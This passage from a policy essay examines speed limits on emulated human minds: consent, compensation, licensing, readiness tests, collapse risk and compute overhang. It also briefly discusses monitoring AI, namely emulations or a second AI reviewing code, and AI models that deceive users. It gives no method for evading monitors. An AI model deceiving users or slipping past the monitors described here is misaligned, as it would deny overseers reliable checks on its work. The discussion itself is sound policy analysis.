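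Enforcing a speed limit could introduce new wrongs, however. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares an emulation to someone with a device in their brain that another person can use to change their personality or kill them. A chip that can hold an emulation to 1× may also be able to slow it to 0.01×. Sandberg suggested that emulated people should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body. Chomanski replies that the officials who enforced such protection would be as imperfect as the people who make emulations. The safest chip would probably enforce the upper limit but give no official the power to slow anyone below 1×.

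Chomanski would rather let emulations choose who protects them. They could hire competing security firms, or change citizenship if a government treated them badly. A national speed limit conflicts with this freedom to choose. If emulations may move to a country without a limit, many will, and the limit will mostly restrain those who can't afford to move. Forbidding them to leave would confine them. A treaty setting the same limit in several countries would ease the conflict, because emulations could move freely among those countries.

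### Reasons that would hold for biological humans

Suppose some biological people were born able to think a thousand times faster than others, and a harmless drug could slow them down. Would the government be right to make them take it?

Protecting other people's wages would be a poor reason to slow emulated people. Few people would accept a law that slowed talented immigrants so that locals could compete with them. Protecting the fast emulated people themselves is hardly a better reason. Competent adults can usually refuse protection, so this reason supports only a right to protection that they may waive.

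Danger to others is a better reason, although Bradley and Saad warn against using it too freely. They compare destroying Emma in supposed self-defence to assassinating innocent scientists whose skills might one day cause a catastrophe. They are also sceptical of appeals to a lesser evil, which people have often used to justify atrocities against outsiders. But slowing somebody down is much less serious than killing them, and governments already restrict what innocent scientists may do with dangerous germs.

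Quarantine may be the closest comparison. It confines people who have done nothing wrong, and most people accept it if the danger is serious, the evidence is good, milder measures would fail and the confinement ends when the danger does. A ban on running at 1,000 times human speed could meet those conditions, since courts could hardly control anyone at that speed. The case for banning twice human speed looks much weaker, because people already put up with delays twice as long. The fairest limit is therefore the highest one that institutions can handle, even though a limit of human speed is the simplest to explain.

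### Consent, compensation and review

Emma could not have agreed to her treatment in advance, because the treatment produced the mind whose agreement was needed. But someone who volunteers for a brain scan can agree beforehand. The clinic could explain the speed limit, who may change it and what will happen if the legislature extends it, and the volunteer could then refuse the scan.

The value of that agreement depends partly on whether the emulation is the same person as the volunteer. If it is, Chomanski notes, people could sign contracts before the procedure to protect their emulated lives. If it is somebody new, the volunteer is more like a parent signing for a child, who may reasonably object later. Bostrom and Shulman think emulation can count as survival, but they don't consider informed consent a reliable safeguard. An unusually compliant person could copy themselves until the copies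 formed a huge exploited underclass, and a dying volunteer might agree to almost anything.

*Consent in flux* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, discusses a proposed right to "cognitive liberty", which would cover free and competent decisions about one's own neural activity. Critics think existing rights already deal with many such concerns. The paper also reports an argument that removing a patient's implant against their will takes away part of the person. By analogy, slowing an emulation that had lived at 5× for years would be harsher than starting a new one at 1×, which is a reason to pass a speed limit before fast emulations exist.

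Bostrom and Shulman suggest that even misaligned AI systems may deserve compensation for restrictions that protect the public, especially if the compensation can wait until the danger has passed. An emulation could be compensated with extra subjective time. If it spends ten years at 1× when it could have run at 5×, it loses 40 subjective years. At $8,000 per subjective hour, providing those years immediately would cost about $2.8 billion. If computing got 30% cheaper every year, the cost after a decade would be about $80 million.

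Bradley and Saad don't think compensation cancels a wrong. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that you can't justify punching a colleague by saying you once supported her pay rise. If the limit is justified, though, compensation is a way to share its burden with the people it protects. Compensation must also reach the right person. Extra years for one copy do nothing for another that the operator has deleted, so operators would have to save each copy's state before shutting it down. Bostrom and Shulman suggest spending around 0.1% of an AI's running budget on such storage, which for a detailed emulation would be about $40 an hour.

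A fixed end date for the speed limit would make the loss smaller and let people plan. But Bradley and Saad argue that letting people develop their abilities later doesn't undo the wrong of having stopped them earlier. Regular review would at least require the government to keep proving that the danger is real. Chomanski doubts that ordinary voters would care enough about emulations to challenge bad rules on their behalf, so emulated people should be able to bring their own cases and see the evidence against them.

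## Using the time gained and lifting the limit

A temporary speed limit is worth having only if people do something useful before it ends. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, this would be meant to let "societal structures and alignment research" catch up. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

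A speed limit on emulations would give institutions time to adapt. Legislatures could decide how copies vote, courts could shorten their procedures, and inspectors could find out whether their step counters work. But the limit would also slow any alignment research done by emulated people.

### Four thousand years of safety research

The best argument against the limit comes from Anna Salamon's talk on emulation as a route to safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work). She gave the talk at the AGI-11 conference (MIRI, 2014, video and transcript) on 4 August 2011 (AGI-11, *Schedule*, 2011).

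At 1,000×, Salamon's project with a four-year lead would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. Developers in a close race may be tempted to skip safety work to save time, but a project with this much time would not need to.

But the computers those researchers use would not speed up with them. At 1,000×, they would wait 2.7 subjective years for a program that takes a day to run. Salamon counts this as an advantage in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, the abstract for the talk, because researchers with plenty of time to think but little computing power would have to understand what they were building rather than rely on brute force. In the talk, Salamon cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The required IQ would stop falling for emulations that ran faster as computers improved, but holding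 emulations at 1× would remove that protection.

Slow computers also make the 4,000 years less useful, because much of today's safety research consists of experiments on AI models. The table shows how many years of ordinary human-speed progress an emulation would make in four clock years, assuming that a human researcher spends a fixed share of the working day waiting for such experiments and can do nothing useful in the meantime.

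| Share of time spent waiting | At 1× | At 5× | At 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 20 years | 4,000 years |
| 1% | 4 years | 19 years | 364 years |
| 20% | 4 years | 11 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 6.7 years | 8 years |

If experiments take up even a fifth of a project's time, an emulation at 5× gets more than half the benefit of one at 1,000×. Salamon's argument is therefore strongest for pure theory. For experimental work, it is a better argument for raising the limit from 1× to 5× than for removing it.

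### Emulations as monitors

Salamon's abstract also claims that fast, numerous emulations would make it easier to monitor later and less humanlike AI. Monitoring AI is a real problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the essay behind the June statement, predicts that human review will slow AI development if people can't check code as quickly as the company's model, Claude, writes it. Anthropic already has a second Claude review every proposed change. In a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of Anthropic's website. An AI reviewer may also share the faults of the AI it is checking, but an emulated human probably wouldn't.

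But emulations at 5× could read only a tiny part of what needs checking. The 20,000 chips that hold one detailed emulation could instead run at least 1,250 copies of a leading AI model. If each copy wrote 2,000 words a minute, together they would produce 2.5 million words a minute. An emulation of someone who reads 250 words a minute would read 1,250 at 5×, or one word in every 2,000. Human reviewers could read the same sample for far less money. Emulations would become useful monitors only if they were heavily compressed or much faster than present chips are likely to allow.

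Cost is just as much of a problem for research. *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude agents an open safety question, roughly whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The same money would pay for 27 minutes of a detailed emulation at 1×, or two and a quarter subjective hours at 5×. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules. Someone might well pay an emulated researcher to make those choices, but a living researcher would charge much less.

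Emulations would probably also arrive too late, after the AI that most needed monitoring had been running for some time. In the online estimate that gave the 5× figure, AGI comes first, and human emulation follows at least six months later, more likely over a year. Even a superintelligent AI would have to wait for brain tissue to absorb chemicals and for laboratory neurons to mature.

All of this changes if governments stop AI development and wait for emulations. The same estimate puts the chance of a world that both agrees on such a pause and has a good use for emulations at about 1%, though that is little more than a guess. Salamon's argument deserves the most weight in that world, because a 1× limit would slow down the researchers everyone was waiting for.

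### A licence for safety work

Licensing a few emulations to exceed the limit for safety research is an obvious compromise, but their work would be hard to confine to safety. A licence that counts subjective hours would control the holder's thinking time but not its subject, and research on controlling powerful AI overlaps heavily with research on building it. For example, a team that finds out why a model deceives its users has also learned something about how to make a more capable model.

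If a laboratory ran 20 emulated researchers at 1,000× for one week, each would get about 19 subjective years, and the team would get 383 years of work in total. They could spend some of that time on safety and the rest on planning how to keep their lead, win the next licence or influence the regulator. Nobody outside could follow what they were doing. If each researcher wrote one report per subjective week, the team would produce almost 2,900 reports a day. At 5×, it would produce about 14, which a small office could read.

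A licence should therefore allow emulations to run no faster than outsiders can review their work, which probably means less than ten times human speed. The licensing body could also require that results leave the laboratory only through reviewers, and could give the same question to two rival teams. It should publish safety findings to everyone at once, unless publication would be dangerous, so that the licence holder gains less from being first. These conditions would make the licence less attractive to companies, so a public laboratory might have to do the work, which brings back the danger that a government will exempt itself from the limit.

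Something similar already happens with AI. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the safety documentation for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which describes new measures that make Claude less effective at helping users develop frontier language models, including work such as building training pipelines and designing AI chips. Anthropic introduced the measures because recent models can speed up their own development, and it continues to use Claude for its own research. There may be good safety reasons for this, but the company that decides who gets the faster research also benefits from it. A speed law should give that decision to someone who doesn't benefit.

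### Slowing emulations while AI runs freely

A law that covers only emulations would not apply to most fast machine thinking. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and collaborated on over 90% of it (Dunya News, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, 2026). Anthropic published the figure alongside other measures of the pace of AI development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and each engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey, the typical researcher there reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it.

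The length of task that AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, and in early 2026 it was around 12 hours of skilled human work. If that continued through a two-year speed limit, the length would double six times, to about 770 hours, or 19 working weeks. An emulated researcher at 1× would gain two years of experience in that time. People have so far kept an advantage in choosing which problems to work on, but it is shrinking. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. In November 2025 the best model's suggestion beat the human choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%. This shows that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgment overall, because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong.

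A limit on emulations alone would give courts and regulators little relief, because companies could still use fast AI to write contracts, find loopholes and prepare lawsuits. It would also put emulated humans at a disadvantage to AI systems whose motives people may trust less. A government worried about fast thinking in general would have to limit AI as well, and should probably do that first.

The likely legal status of emulations is still a reason to limit them separately. An emulated person might vote, own property, hold public office and have a right not to be switched off. An AI system's owner can shut it down if it causes trouble, but a state that respected emulated people's rights would have fewer ways to deal with a citizen who thinks a thousand times faster than its judges. This supports limiting emulations' speed when they vote, litigate or govern, but it gives much less support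 to slowing an emulated mathematician who competes with unrestricted AI.

### The second transition

Even if emulations came first, AI would probably follow unless the society of emulations found a stable way to stop AI research. Salamon calls emulation "not a stable state", because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. Society would then go through two dangerous transitions, whereas going straight to AI involves one.

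Developing emulations before AI makes sense only if they make the later transition to AI much safer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and the arrival of emulations carries a 10% risk of its own. If emulations reduced the later risk from AI to 20%, the combined risk would be 28%, barely an improvement. They would have to reduce the AI risk below about 22% to lower the total at all. A speed limit could help by making the arrival of emulations safer, but it would defeat its purpose if it also stopped them from making the transition to AI safer.

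Some critics of Hanson's scenario think the time between the two transitions would be so short that the age of emulations is hardly worth studying. They imagine a million emulations of the best AI researchers, each a hundred times as productive as an average researcher and running at a million times human speed. Together, these emulations would work a hundred billion times faster than a thousand ordinary researchers and make three centuries of progress in a tenth of a second.

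Hanson replies that a million emulations at that speed would cost as much as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. He adds that they could speed up other fields just as much, which would leave AI no further ahead relative to the rest of the economy. He also argues that most innovation comes from outside formal research, and that where economists have measured progress, it seems to rise only with about the square root of the number of researchers. He thinks studying emulated brains might help AI research in particular, but by less than a factor of two.

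The argument depends mostly on the reply about cost. If progress rose with the square root of total research effort, the critics' tenth of a second would still become only about eight hours. Hanson instead measures time in doublings of the economy. At past rates, he expected ordinary AI to need about 20 more doublings to reach human level. If emulations arrived halfway, ten would remain, and an emulation economy might double every month. Those doublings would take ten months for humans and their courts, but emulations would experience them as at least ten centuries, since Hanson expects a whole career to fit into one doubling.

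So emulations might shorten the interval very little in Hanson's terms and still leave human institutions almost no time. A 1× limit would bring the two measures closer together. It would slow research and economic growth, which would probably lengthen the interval in clock time, and emulations would experience the same number of years as everyone else. But Hanson assumed that ordinary AI was centuries away, which now looks wrong. It is now more likely that emulations will arrive after society has already gone through the transition to AI, too late for a speed limit on emulations to delay it.

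### Ways to end the limit

The simplest way to end the limit is to set a date on which it expires unless the government wins a new vote to keep it. But the courts may not be ready by then, and companies can prepare for the date by buying the fastest hardware they can get. Lifting the limit only once tests of readiness are passed avoids these problems, but that may never happen. A regulator that would lose most of its staff when the limit ended has little reason to declare that everyone is ready.

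A law could combine tests with a deadline and raise the limit in steps. For example, it might start at 1×, allow 2× after three years and allow 5× three years later. If institutions failed the tests for a step, the legislature could delay that step by up to two years, but then the limit would rise anyway. The programme would take six to ten years.

If the legislature did nothing, the limit would rise by only one step. This default matters because automatically extending the current limit could keep emulated people restricted through neglect, while automatically removing it would expose everyone else to all the risk at once. Once the limit reaches 5×, the law should require a new decision before raising it further. Detailed emulations might not be able to run faster than that anyway, so the next step would mostly affect compressed ones, which legislators would know much more about by then.

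The three years at each step also provide evidence of how emulated people cope with living faster than their human relatives. At 2×, they experience two years for every one their relatives do. The government may need to lower the limit again if something goes wrong, so operators should have to explain this before anyone speeds up.

### What institutions would have to pass

A useful starting rule is that emulated people shouldn't have more subjective time to evade a decision than they had at 1×. An institution would then have to work twice as fast at 2× and five times as fast at 5×. The periods in the first column are examples, not legal standards.

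| Procedure | Time allowed at 1× | At 2× | At 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency court order | 48 hours | 24 hours | 9.6 hours |
| Appeal by someone wrongly slowed | 30 days | 15 days | 6 days |
| Agency review of a new practice | 90 days | 45 days | 18 days |
| Civil trial | 2 years | 1 year | Under 5 months |

Some of these look achievable. Judges already issue emergency orders within hours, and agencies could employ emulations or AI to sort evidence. Fitting a complicated trial into five months would be much harder, because human witnesses and lawyers need time to prepare. A legislature could reasonably let subjective waits double for ordinary trials and keep the strict rule for emergencies. Because a court could otherwise pass by ruling quickly and badly, the legislature should also check the quality of decisions, for example by having a second panel rehear a random sample.

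Inspectors need a different kind of test. An independent team could run a dummy simulation at 20% over the limit, at 20 sites chosen by lot, without telling the regulator. The dummy would use the ordinary step counters but simulate a random network of neurons, so that nobody would experience the test. The regulator might pass if it caught at least 19 of the 20 within five minutes. A regulator that catches 99% of violations would pass about 98% of the time, and one that catches 80% would pass about 7% of the time.

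Another drill would check whether the regulator can bring a whole site back to 1× within ten minutes, without pausing or deleting anybody. A country in competition with others should also test foreign compliance. The AI industry faces the same problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic favours a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions and each can verify that the others have slowed down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds Anthropic's warning that a "bad actor" might otherwise use the slowdown to get ahead in secret. Fortune thought an agreement unlikely because three of the main laboratories were preparing to go public.

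As a practical test, inspectors from each country could choose emulation sites in the others at short notice and compare the step counts with their own clocks. If a government refused, its partners would know before going further that they couldn't rely on it.

An auditor separate from both the regulator and the operators should run all these tests and publish the results. Emulated people should have seats on the auditing body, because they bear the consequences of every failed test.

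### The chance of an early collapse

A careful exit plan is useless if the limit fails before the plan is complete. A court might strike the law down, a treaty partner might withdraw, or the pressures of competition might make cheating normal. Suppose the risk of collapse stays constant at a rate of 1/12 a month, so that limits last 12 months on average. The chance of surviving *t* months is then e^(−*t*/12), which for 24 months is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. (If collapse could happen only once a month, with a chance of exactly 1/12 each time, the answer would be 12.4%.)

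The rate is an illustration borrowed from the online estimate's treatment of a pause in AI development. No one has data on how long a speed limit would last. Longer average lifetimes give the following chances:

| Average lifetime | Survives 2 years | Survives 6 years | Survives 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.5% | 0.2% | Almost never |
| 5 years | 67% | 30% | 14% |
| 20 years | 90% | 74% | 61% |
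| 50 years | 96% | 89% | 82% |

A programme of six to ten years therefore needs a law that would last for decades if nobody repealed it. An ordinary national statute could last that long, but expecting the same of an agreement between rivals seems optimistic. The true risk would probably change over time. It might fall as companies got used to the rule, or rise as faster hardware made breaking it more profitable.

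Governments can prepare for the limit failing early by doing the quickest and most valuable work first. If the limit lasts one year on average, a six-month reform has a 61% chance of being finished in time, and a two-year reform has a 13.5% chance. Cutting three months off the two-year reform would raise its chance to about 17%. Emergency court procedures and trustworthy counters should therefore come before a complete code of emulation law.

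### Capacity that builds up behind the limit

The later a limit fails, the more sudden the change may be, because the overhang may be larger. An overhang is computing capacity that a restriction leaves unused and that people could use as soon as it ends. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would grow 39-fold in four years.

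That figure measures sales, but an overhang depends on the total stock of chips. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would grow about 46-fold in four years. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, but much of that gain may not carry over to brain simulation. Growth could also slow. Quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant.

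Emulations wouldn't necessarily jump to 39× with 39 times as much computing, because AI companies would be using most of the new chips and emulation companies could lawfully use others to run more copies at 1×. The new capacity would stay unused only if the law also restricted copies and AI, or if nobody wanted the chips. But chips already in use could still add to the shock, because an owner who expected to earn more from emulations could switch them over within days.

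Communication delays would also prevent much of the capacity from being used to increase speed. A detailed emulation might reach only about 5× on 39 times as many chips. But every emulation already running could go from 1× to 5× on its existing hardware as soon as someone changed the setting. This part of the overhang exists from the first day and doesn't depend on growth in chip sales.

The next table starts with ten detailed emulations at 1×. By the online estimate, these would use about 0.5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2026. The table assumes that the available hardware grows 39-fold over four years, that companies want all the emulations they can run, and that 5× remains the highest practical speed.

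| Rules during and after the four years | Just before the speed limit ends | Soon after | Increase in subjective hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap on copies | 390 emulations at 1× | 390 at 5× | 5-fold |
| Cap on copies stays in force | 10 at 1× | 10 at 5× | 5-fold |
| Cap on copies ends at the same time | 10 at 1× | 390 at 5× | 195-fold |

The worst case is lifting the limits on copies and speed together. A government that has imposed both should therefore end them separately, first raising the permitted speed in steps and then letting the population grow gradually. If both limits failed unexpectedly after two years, hardware would have grown about sixfold and subjective hours could rise about 31-fold.

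Heavily compressed emulations would be harder to manage. One that needs eight H100s at 1× could in principle use 312 to reach 39×, if its parts rarely had to exchange data. Stopping at 5× on the way up would matter much more for these emulations, because the hardware wouldn't limit them to that speed.
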